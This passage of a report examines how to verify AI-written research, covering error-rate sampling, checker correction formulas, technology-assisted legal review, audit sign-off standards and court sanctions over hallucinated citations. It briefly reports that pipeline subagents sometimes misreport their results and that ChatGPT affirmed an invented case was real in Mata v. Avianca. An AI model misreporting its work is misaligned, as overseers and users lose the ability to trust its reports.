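Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running each system on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Mathematical flags were much less reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are less certain than the detection rates because the researchers checked mathematical flags with a module from Skepthical, their own reviewer and one of the systems under test. They compared the model judges' detection verdicts with a person's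 on only one paper.

### Sampling the finished claims

A random sample of claims contains only real errors, so there is no question of whether they resemble real ones. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If people check 300 claims and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, so up to 100 claims in a collection of 10,000 could still be wrong. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

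Detecting rare errors requires larger samples. If 0.39% of references are invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 31% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%, people would have to check 3,000 claims and find no errors.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample, but even the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many. If a reviewer notices 60% of errors and finds none in a sample of 300 claims, the upper bound is about 1.7% rather than 1%. Claims that rest on the same source are often wrong together, so 300 claims from 20 sources provide less evidence than 300 from 200. The sample also has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the claims that are easiest to look up will probably underestimate the report's error rate.

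### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so an owner may want to use the checker's own flags to estimate the error rate. The raw share of flagged claims is misleading, because it leaves out the errors that the checker missed and includes its false alarms. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

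Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of sound claims that the checker leaves unflagged. If a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of claims, the estimated true share of unsound claims is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%.

Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 would then be wrong. The checker would flag 53 of these, plus 47 of the 933 sound claims. Nearly half its flags would therefore be false, even though it flags only 5% of sound claims. Zubeldia and colleagues' false-alarm figures can't be used in the formula because they give the share of flags that were false, not the share of sound claims that a system flagged.

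The owner has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have also checked, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected error rate. If the 95% comes from 100 sound claims, of which the checker passed 95, the true specificity could be from about 89% to 98%. The corrected error rate would be 10.3% at a specificity of 98% and zero at 90%, while at 89% the formula gives a negative number. When most claims are sound, checking more sound claims by hand therefore improves the estimate of the corrected error rate more than planting extra errors does.

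Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to model judges and added a confidence interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. In one example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and marks 30% of all answers as correct. Even if the judge graded unlimited answers, people would have to grade about 200 to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, to decide which kind people should grade more of. They define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so anyone applying their method to an error checker has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

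Kim, Yoon and colleagues used the same correction when they estimated how often two peer reviewers raise the same point. In testing, their model judge correctly identified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. They applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, which the test pairs had not included. They acknowledge that this step is plausible but untested. A pipeline runs the same risk if it tests a checker on medical reports and then applies the correction to legal ones.

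The correction stops working when a checker cannot tell errors from sound claims. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a checker that flags 20% of wrong claims and 20% of sound ones. It is also zero for a gate that never flags anything, such as Lumivate's. That gate has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0/0, and no calculation can recover the error rate from the gate's output.

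### Document review in litigation

Lawyers have faced the problem of not knowing what a search has missed for decades. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may hold millions of documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers thought their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

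In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these labels to sort the rest. In one common protocol, the lawyers also label a control set that the software never trains on, and compare its predictions with their labels. In another, there is no separate training phase, and the software keeps learning while lawyers work through the documents it ranks highest. Both protocols need a test at the end, because people will never read most of the documents the software discards.

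Andrew Peck was the first judge to approve such software, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). He relied on the safeguards around it and told lawyers to include "appropriate quality control testing". Later courts dealt with the tests themselves. Ahmadia and colleagues list *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) among the cases with validation protocols. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the court described the value of an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the discarded documents. In a 2024 order in litigation against Uber, the court required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum. Such figures can reveal a bad review, as they did in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

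Suppose a review finds 3,600 relevant documents and discards 100,000. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find that six are relevant.

1. The elusion rate, which is the relevant share of the discarded documents, is 6 / 1,500 = 0.4%.
2. The discarded set therefore contains about 0.4% × 100,000 = 400 relevant documents.
3. Recall is about 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 90%.

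The estimate is rough because it is based on only six documents. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 150 to 870, which puts recall between 81% and 96%. Elusion and recall also have different denominators, so an elusion rate of 0.4% does not mean that the review found 99.6% of the relevant documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an elusion rate of 5% corresponds to a recall of only 55%.

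Lawyers have sometimes relied on standard sample sizes that give less precision than they appear to. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, the number of documents needed to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points. In an example with 100,000 discarded documents, an error of two points is 2,000 documents, more than half the number of relevant documents found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the same margin does not apply to recall. Another popular sample size, 385, estimates recall to within five points only if all 385 documents are relevant. If 2% of documents are relevant, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to include 385 relevant ones.

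*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of document-review specialists, argues that sampling only the discarded set is inadequate. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have already marked relevant or irrelevant, which would reveal labeling mistakes. The equivalent in a report pipeline is to sample both the claims that the checker flagged and those it passed.

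The litigation method can also test the assumption behind seeded errors. In the earlier example, 80% recall on planted errors implied that about 30 real errors remained. If the checker had passed 6,000 claims, people who read a random 600 of them should find about three errors. If they find 12, the checker has probably missed about 120 errors, and its recall on real ones is nearer 50%. In that case, the planted errors were too easy to catch, and the owner should plant harder ones before relying on the test again.

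### When a language model sorts the documents

Ahmadia and colleagues describe how lawyers now apply the control-set protocol to language models. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes the relevant material, and the model classifies the control set. People label the same documents without seeing the model's answers. If the two sets of labels differ too much, the lawyer revises the prompt and tries again. A prompt revised several times on one control set may fit that set better than the rest of the documents, so the final recall figure should come from a fresh sample. Three of the article's five authors work at Relativity, which sells a tool of this kind, but the method does not depend on the vendor.

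LinkedIn used that tool, Relativity aiR, to make the final relevance decisions in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (July 2026), while people checked samples from each category. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the court treated the tool like any other review method. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. The court refused because they had not identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn handed over and had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the plaintiffs never challenged the use of the tool, so the court did not have to decide how accurate such a tool must be.

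A year earlier, another judge in the same federal district had allowed more scrutiny. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, the judge let Uber examine samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items their lawyers had marked relevant. Courts therefore have an accepted way to measure what a review missed, but they do not always make the reviewing party share the result.

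Some specialists doubt that the usual statistics are enough. Cameron (2026) attended a mock hearing in which the judge upheld review by a language model because of its recall and precision, and in *Comment* called this reliance "precisely the problem". Recall counts every relevant document equally, so a review with 90% recall could still miss the one that decides the case. Similarly, a check that finds 90% of the errors in a report could still miss an error in its main conclusion. An owner can reduce this risk by having people check every claim on which the conclusion depends and only a sample of the others.

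### What research systems disclose

Outsiders can test a research system's claims only if its developers release the necessary material. In an August 2026 survey of autonomous research systems, Ding and colleagues examined what developers release. They screened 125 works, included 35 and coded 26 in full, of which 24 were runnable systems. Most of these released code, but fewer than half released random seeds or execution traces, and fewer than half reported a novelty check.

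The survey turns these findings into a checklist for reviewers. Each item addresses one way a result can mislead. Ding and colleagues measured how many systems meet the first five items and proposed the last three for future use.

| What developers should disclose | Problem it addresses | Minimum evidence | Systems that disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of those points | 88% |
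| Code | A run that nobody can repeat | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or traces | A run that nobody can repeat | Material for re-running it | 38% |
| Novelty check | Old results presented as new | The method and a sampled check | 38% |
| Number of attempts and how the result was chosen | Reporting only the best run | The number and the selection rule | 67% |
| Origin and strength of the baseline | An unfairly weak comparison | The source and tuning effort | Not measured |
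| Independence of the reviewer | A system approving its own work | An evaluator separate from the generator | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Choosing problems to suit the system | A dated registration | Not measured |

The checklist's standards are stricter than the survey's measures. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so fewer than 83% of systems may meet the checklist's standard for code. For novelty, they counted systems that reported any method, but a model's check of its own idea counts as weak evidence under the checklist.

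Some of the percentages also depend on who classified the systems. One person classified all of them from their full texts, and a second person independently classified ten of them on four questions. They agreed 90% of the time on what developers had released, but only 60% on novelty checks, 60% on how results were selected and 50% on how autonomous a system was. The second person read only abstracts, which may explain much of the disagreement. This also makes the 90% harder to interpret because, according to the survey, abstracts rarely mention released code. The gap between code and seeds is probably real, but the figures for novelty and selection are best read as rough.

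No item on the checklist covers how many errors a system's own checks miss. A developer could satisfy all eight items with a reviewer that is independent of the writer but catches 30% of errors. A ninth item could require the results of a seeded-error test, including the types of error planted, the number found and the share of sound claims wrongly flagged. Developers could also have people outside the team check a random sample of the claims that passed, much as audit regulators inspect a selection of finished audits.

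## How do financial auditors review and sign off their work?

Before the auditors of a listed company release their report, senior staff review junior staff's work and the partner in charge reviews the most important parts. Another partner, who did not work on the audit, must then approve the release. Outside inspectors may examine the file later. A research pipeline could copy much of this arrangement, including the second partner's power to stop a report. But there is only limited evidence that the second partner's review improves audits, and the system works partly because auditors face penalties that cannot be applied to software.

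In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and reports whether they give a fair picture of its finances. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

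An invented case shows what each layer of review adds. A manufacturer reports a profit of $10 million. Its warehouse holds machine parts, valued at $3 million, that have not sold for two years. If nobody will buy them, the company has to write off their value, and its profit falls to $7 million. The managers tell the auditors that a new customer has promised to buy all the parts.

### The partner in charge

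*AS 1201*, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, gives each audit's engagement partner primary responsibility for the work. Supervisors tell staff what each procedure is for, how and when to carry it out, and what might affect the result. Later they check that the staff did the work and documented it, that it served its purpose, and that the results support the conclusions. Riskier accounts and less experienced staff require closer supervision. The partner can share these tasks with colleagues, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility.

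The partner must also read enough of the file to determine that the team followed the plan, made appropriate judgements and gathered sufficient evidence for the report's conclusions. In the invented case, a junior auditor who doubts the managers' account has a duty to raise the matter. The engagement partner must then examine the evidence, because the profit changes by 30% depending on whether that account is right.

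Large audits often involve other firms, for example to audit a foreign subsidiary. The lead auditor gives the other firm written instructions, including the main risks and the size of error that matters, and reviews its planned procedures. Afterwards, the other firm states in writing whether it followed the instructions and explains any departures. The lead auditor then reviews documents from the other firm's work and decides whether to get more evidence. A lead agent in a research pipeline could require the same kind of statement from its subagents, but it should check the statements against their logs, because subagents sometimes misreport their results.

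The international rules have a similar structure. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* explains that its revisions aimed to strengthen quality management in individual audits, through ISA 220, and across each firm's work. The standard for firms is now ISQM 1.

### A file that an outsider can follow

Each review depends on the team's working papers, which record what the auditors did, what they found and what they concluded. PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand all of this. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, which dates from the drafting of these rules, traces the experienced-auditor requirement to a US government auditing standard. It also says that initials on a checklist are not enough to prove that someone did the work.

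Auditors must record their tests in specific detail. If they test a sample of invoices, they can record that they started at invoice 452 and took every 40th one, so that another person could repeat the test on the same invoices. A research pipeline could record its searches in the same way, with the exact query, the database, the date and the rule for choosing which results to open.

Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions on significant matters and record how they dealt with it. If the junior auditor still disagrees after the partner accepts the managers' account, the file should include that disagreement. A pipeline that stores only the sources supporting its final text would not meet this requirement, because a reviewer could not see what the writer had read and rejected.

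If an auditor later finds a gap in the file, they need persuasive evidence that the work was done. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not enough alone. A language model's later account of how it reached a figure should be treated the same way, because the model may have no record of the steps.

Auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before releasing the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. A rule change described by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened this limit from 45 days. After that, auditors may add documents but not remove any, and each addition must show its date, author and reason. Firms keep the file for seven years.

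### A second partner who can stop the report

In an engagement quality review, someone outside the audit team examines the team's most important judgements. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires one for every audit under the board's standards. The firm can appoint an outsider, but a reviewer from within the firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position. The reviewer must be independent of the client and know enough to have led the audit. To stay objective, the reviewer may not make decisions for the team.

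The review runs through the whole audit. The reviewer:

1. examines how the team planned the work, including how large an error it would treat as important;
2. evaluates the risks the team identified, including fraud, and any other significant risks that the review brings to light;
3. considers how the team dealt with errors in the accounts and weaknesses in the client's controls;
4. reviews the firm's assessment of its own independence from the client;
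5. reads the financial statements, the draft report and the summary of significant findings, and confirms with the engagement partner that no significant matter remains unresolved.

The reviewer cannot approve the report's release if they know of a significant engagement deficiency. Under AS 1220, such a deficiency exists when the team did not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, the team reached the wrong overall conclusion, the report is not appropriate in the circumstances, or the firm is not independent of the client. The firm cannot let the client use the report without the reviewer's approval.

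In the invented case, the reviewer asks for evidence of the new customer and finds only a note of what the managers said. If the parts are important enough to the accounts, this is a significant deficiency even if the customer is real. The team could ask for a signed order or contact the customer directly. If the customer denies making the promise, the company has to correct its accounts or the auditors have to change their opinion.

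The international standard on these reviews, *International Standard on Quality Management 2* (ISQM 2), has similar rules but differs in some details.

| Rule | PCAOB's AS 1220 | ISQM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When a former engagement partner may become the reviewer | After two audits under another partner, with an exemption for some firms | After at least two years |
| What has to wait for the review | The client's use of the report | The date on the report, which the engagement partner cannot add until the review is complete |
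| What happens if the reviewer still objects | The reviewer withholds approval and records the reasons | The reviewer notifies a suitable person in the firm that the review cannot be completed |

ISQM 2 also requires firms to appoint reviewers who have enough time and authority. Many AI pipelines with a human reviewer guarantee neither. Another useful rule requires the reviewer to assess whether the engagement partner was involved enough to judge the team's conclusions. A reviewer of AI-written research could ask the same about the person about to sign it.

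### Does the reviewer see enough?

An engagement quality reviewer depends heavily on what the audit team provides. Under both standards, the reviewer talks to the team and reads its documents. ISQM 2 calls for the reviewer to review selected documents but does not require them to gather evidence. If the manufacturer's auditors never noticed the unsold parts, or left them out of the file, the reviewer would probably not discover them.

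The reviewer's approval therefore means only that someone competent looked at the main judgements with due care and knew of no serious deficiency. Under ISQM 2, the review is not meant to establish whether the whole audit complied with the rules.

The reviewer's independence also has limits. AS 1220 requires independence from the client, but the reviewer is usually a partner in the firm that earns the fee. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA (2019), told the international standard-setter that its inspections had often found reviewers insufficiently objective. Some had taken no part in the audit but still had interests too closely aligned with other people's. An AI reviewer from another developer has no share in the fee, but it may miss the same errors as the writer, and a waiting period cannot fix that.

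The best direct evidence on the US rule, AS 1220, comes from the staff of the PCAOB, the board that wrote it. *Engagement Quality Review* reports that after the rule took effect, reviewers became involved earlier and firms reconsidered how they assigned them. The staff also found some evidence that audits improved, and no significant unintended consequences. They caution that their study cannot show the rule caused the improvement. Other changes over the same period could have improved audits, and the board has an interest in its rule's success. Earlier involvement is still a plausible benefit, because a reviewer who objects to the plan can change the work before the team does it.

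### The firm's own system

An audit firm's quality-control system is supposed to prevent problems that reviewing one audit at a time will not reveal, such as poor staff training or partners with too many clients. The new US standard for these systems, the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year to give firms more time.

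Each year, the firm has to identify what could prevent its audits from meeting the rules. It rates each risk as if there were no controls, then designs controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It monitors whether they work, corrects any faults and reports to the PCAOB on the system as a whole. In a research pipeline, a similar risk is that the writer cites pages it never opened. The pipeline's owner would first judge how likely and damaging this is without a citation check, then decide how good the check has to be.

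QC 1000 also assigns responsibility to particular people. The firm's highest-ranking executive is accountable for the quality control system, and both that executive and the person who runs the system must certify the annual report to the PCAOB. Their performance evaluations should take the results into account, and quality should be critical to how the firm pays its staff. Firms also need a way for people to report misconduct without retaliation. These rules give executives who do not work on the audits a personal reason to prevent bad ones.

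In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) loosened QC 1000 before it took effect. The amendments removed a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies or other issuers appoint at least one independent outsider to assess how they evaluated their own quality-control systems. They also let firms assign some quality-control roles to people outside the firm, split those roles among several people, and keep the system's records for five years instead of seven. The PCAOB said the changes would reduce costs without compromising investor protection. The SEC approved them on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

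Removing the outsider weakens the check on the largest firms, which may now judge their own systems without an independent opinion until the PCAOB inspects them. Dividing a role among several people may also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a failure.

Under another amendment, a firm that finds a deficient audit must look for similar deficiencies in its other audits only if the problem led, or could have led, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Pipeline owners would do well to adopt at least this narrower rule. If a parsing fault gives one report a wrong figure, every report that used the same software may contain a similar error, and correcting only the one a reader complained about would leave any other errors in place.

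### Outside inspection and penalties

The PCAOB inspects the firms it regulates and can discipline them. This matters because companies pay for their own audits, so a firm that blocks too many reports might lose clients. Companies also fund the inspections, but an individual company can't withhold its money if it dislikes the result, because most of the PCAOB's income comes from a compulsory fee. The SEC (2026) set this fee at $306.0 million for 2026, of which $280.3 million comes from listed companies and the rest from brokers and dealers.

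The PCAOB is not fully independent either. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, which fell by 9.4% in 2026. The current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). His experience may help him recognise poor audits, but he now regulates his former firm.

An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts were right. If the manufacturer's new customer pays in full, the auditors will still have failed to obtain enough evidence. Inspectors therefore judge the work separately from its outcome. Similarly, a research report is deficient if its author guessed a figure, even if the figure later proves correct.

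In May 2024, the SEC punished the audit firm BF Borgers after finding that it had deliberately and systematically failed to follow PCAOB standards in hundreds of audits and quarterly reviews. Rules on supervision and review by a second partner evidently did not prevent this, and they probably cannot when a firm's leaders are unwilling to apply them. The main safeguard in such cases is an outside body that can demand files and impose penalties.

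Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. A weakness in a firm's system can affect hundreds of audits, so examining the system may be an efficient use of a smaller budget. But a system can look well designed and still let bad work through, as Lumivate's automatic gate did, so inspectors will still need to read finished files to find out whether the system works.

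### When a model does part of the audit

Auditors, like research teams, have begun to face the question of what the file must contain when software did the work. QC 1000 covers technology in general terms. A firm's tools must be reliable and secure, and auditors must know how to use them when they gather and evaluate evidence. If a tool comes from another company, the firm must understand how that company develops and maintains it, and must adapt the tool where necessary.

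These rules would be hard to apply to a commercial language model because its developer may disclose little about how it was trained and may update it during an audit. An audit firm could partly compensate by testing the model on the firm's own documents and repeating the test after each update.

AS 1215 does not list prompts or model versions among the things that auditors must record, but its outsider test would probably require them. Suppose a model reads 5,000 sales contracts and flags 40 as unusual. An experienced auditor could not understand that procedure without knowing:

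- which contracts the model read and which it failed to open;
- which model and version the team used, and with what instructions;
- how the team tested whether the model missed unusual contracts;
- what the team did about each of the 40;
- who reviewed the results, and when.

AS 1215 requires the file to show a human review, so the last item has to name a person. A second model could help that person by pointing out contracts to reread, but its approval would not replace their review. The engagement partner would also remain responsible for the work. Delegating it to colleagues does not reduce that responsibility, and delegating it to software presumably does not either.

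### What a research pipeline could adopt

Software can enforce some audit rules more strictly than a firm can. It can block the release of any document that lacks an approval, and it can record the date every time. Other rules work only if somebody has a licence, a salary or a reputation to lose.

| Audit rule | Version for a research pipeline | What software alone would not provide |
|---|---|---|
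| A second partner must approve release | A gate holds the report until a reviewer outside the writing process approves it | A reviewer who could be punished for careless approval |
| An outsider can follow the file | The pipeline stores sources, logs, prompts, versions and rejected evidence | Someone outside the team who reads the file |
| Nobody can delete documents from the final file | The storage system blocks deletion and logs every addition | Very little |
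| An executive certifies the firm's quality-control report | A named executive certifies the measured error rates of the checks | The certification itself, which depends on a person |
| A regulator inspects finished work | Outside testers choose reports and examine their files | The legal power to demand files and impose penalties |

An engagement quality reviewer reads only selected documents because a partner's time is limited. A pipeline could improve on this by having software compare every number and quotation with the stored evidence before the human review begins. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the evidence answers the question and supports the conclusions. To do this, the reviewer needs access to the full record and the authority to send the work back, even when a client is waiting.

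### Reports that the audit rules do not cover

These audit rules do not apply to an accounting firm's consultancy or marketing reports. AS 1220 requires a second reviewer for audits, reviews of interim financial information and certain reports about brokers and dealers. QC 1000 covers work under PCAOB standards. ISQM 2 extends to some other assurance and related services, but not to articles that a firm publishes to attract clients. The EY, KPMG and PwC reports with false references were published to attract clients, so the audit standards did not require a partner from outside the team to approve them.

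The Big Four could apply the same engagement quality review to these reports, since they already have people trained to do it. But the review alone might not have caught the false references, because a partner who examined only the main judgements could easily have approved a report without opening its footnotes. The firms would also have needed a person or a program to look up every source.

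## What do courts require of those who submit AI-written work?

Every written motion in a US federal court must be signed, and the signature certifies that the signer made a reasonable inquiry first. Judges have mostly applied this existing duty to AI-written filings instead of creating a new one. They have punished the people who signed or supervised the work, regardless of which program produced the text, but courts still receive filings with invented citations.

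### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court makes a certification, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it". To the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they certify that:

1. they have no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
2. existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims;
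3. evidence supports their factual claims, or probably will after further investigation;
4. they have reasonable grounds for any facts they deny.

Under the rule, judges assess whether the signer made a reasonable inquiry, not whether every statement turns out to be true. A lawyer who reads a case carefully but misjudges its meaning may have complied. Reasonableness depends partly on how much time the signer had, but looking up a case takes minutes, so a tight deadline is a weak excuse for citing one that does not exist. A judge can sanction the lawyer, the firm or the client, and the firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The penalty must be no greater than needed to deter repetition.

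Lawyers also have professional duties, which most states base on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The duty of candour forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct any they have made. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real does not breach this duty at first, but does if they learn the truth and fail to correct the error. The duty to supervise requires managers and senior lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers, assistants and outside services meet the same standards.

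### How much checking does the ABA ask for?

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state enforces its own version of the rules. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts in AI. The amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate. The opinion does not say how large the test should be. If a test on 50 contracts found no mistakes, the rule of three implies that the tool could still make mistakes on up to about 6% of the full set. That error rate might be acceptable for a first look at a company's leases, but not for a list of every contract that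 a buyer could cancel.

The opinion also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer's experience gives good reason to trust it. This seems too lenient for research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time even though they retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may hallucinate less, but a lawyer can't tell how much less from the product's name.

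The standard for court filings is stricter. Before submitting AI output, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to mention controlling authority. Lawyers can rely on a sample when sorting documents in the office, but they must check every citation in a brief.

### Who wrote it, who signed it, who paid

*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) identifies *Mata v. Avianca* as the first federal case to address AI hallucinations in a legal filing. In 2025, an English court decided *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* together, and Australia's Federal Court decided *Murray v Victoria*. In all four cases, someone had to answer for false references that another person had produced.

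| Case | Who produced the references | Who signed or submitted them | Who failed to check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | Steven Schwartz, with ChatGPT | Peter LoDuca, his colleague | Both lawyers | A $5,000 penalty, shared by the two lawyers and their firm |
| *Ayinde*, England, 2025 | A trainee barrister | The barrister, through a law centre | The barrister and the law centre | £2,000 in costs from each, and referrals to regulators |
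| *Al-Haroun*, England, 2025 | The client, with AI tools | His solicitor | The solicitor | Referral to the solicitors' regulator |
| *Murray*, Australia, 2025 | A junior solicitor, with Google Scholar | Her firm | The junior solicitor and her supervisor | The firm paid costs that the errors had caused |

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court that heard *Mata*, so LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up the cases it cited. Schwartz testified that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

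Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz then obtained invented extracts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed those too. Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, precedent in his circuit required him to find bad faith, not just carelessness. He based that finding partly on how LoDuca and Schwartz behaved after Avianca's challenge, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem earlier. He also ordered them to notify their client and each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

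In *Ayinde*, a homeless man's claim against a London council cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's lawyers questioned the citations, his law centre dismissed the mistakes as cosmetic. His barrister denied using AI to write the document. The court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. It found sufficient grounds for contempt proceedings but did not begin them, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault.

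Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited in *Al-Haroun* did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, which the court found extraordinary. The court said that written guidance was not enough and the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms had to take practical measures. It would examine in future hearings whether they had done so. This makes managers responsible as well as the signer, much as QC 1000 does for audit firms.

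The judge in *Murray* took a similar view of supervision. The junior solicitor had not verified her Google Scholar results, but the judge also blamed her inexperience and the lack of a system for checking her work, and her firm had to pay rather than its client.

Penalties in 2026 have varied. Damien Charlotin's database of hallucination cases includes *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, decided in California in May, in which a lawyer cited one invented case. The court imposed a $1,000 penalty, required training, and ordered the lawyer to send the decision to the client and the Bar. The entry for *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, decided in Maryland in January, lists one invented case and several fabricated or misrepresented exhibits or submissions, but lists no sanction.

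### Sullivan & Cromwell's failed review

Large firms with formal review processes make the same mistake. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained invented and incorrect citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

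Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to the judge on 18 April to apologise on behalf of the whole team. The firm listed three pages of errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the letter's admission that the team had not followed the firm's AI policies and that a separate review of legal citations had not caught the false ones. The letter did not name the AI tool, PYMNTS reports.

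The second failure is more instructive because a citation review should catch an invented case whether a person or an AI wrote it. Looking up every citation would have exposed the invented ones, so the reviewers probably checked only some of them, or only their format. The firm told the court that it was considering changes to its training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). More training may help less than software that blocks filing until it has found every cited case in a legal database. A person would still have to judge whether each case supports the argument.

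The firm responded to the discovery of its errors far better than the lawyers in *Mata* did. Dietderich called the opposing firm on a Friday to thank it and wrote to the judge the next day. The firm then reviewed all its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

### Do sanctions deter?

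The database kept by Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, includes decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually invented citations. He writes, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it does not track every false citation or every use of AI in court. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) notes that the database also covers cases where someone only suspects AI use. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor's blog.

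The database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that no court wrote about. An analysis by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, excluded one lawyer because there was no written opinion yet, although judges had questioned him about hallucinations in his briefs. The database also counts a case with one wrong citation the same as a case with dozens, so it measures how often courts confront the problem, not how many false references lawyers file.

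Four reports show how the total has grown: Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026), the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and one from Vaquill.

| Date of report or count | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | – |
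| 23 April 2026 | 1,333 | 5.4 |
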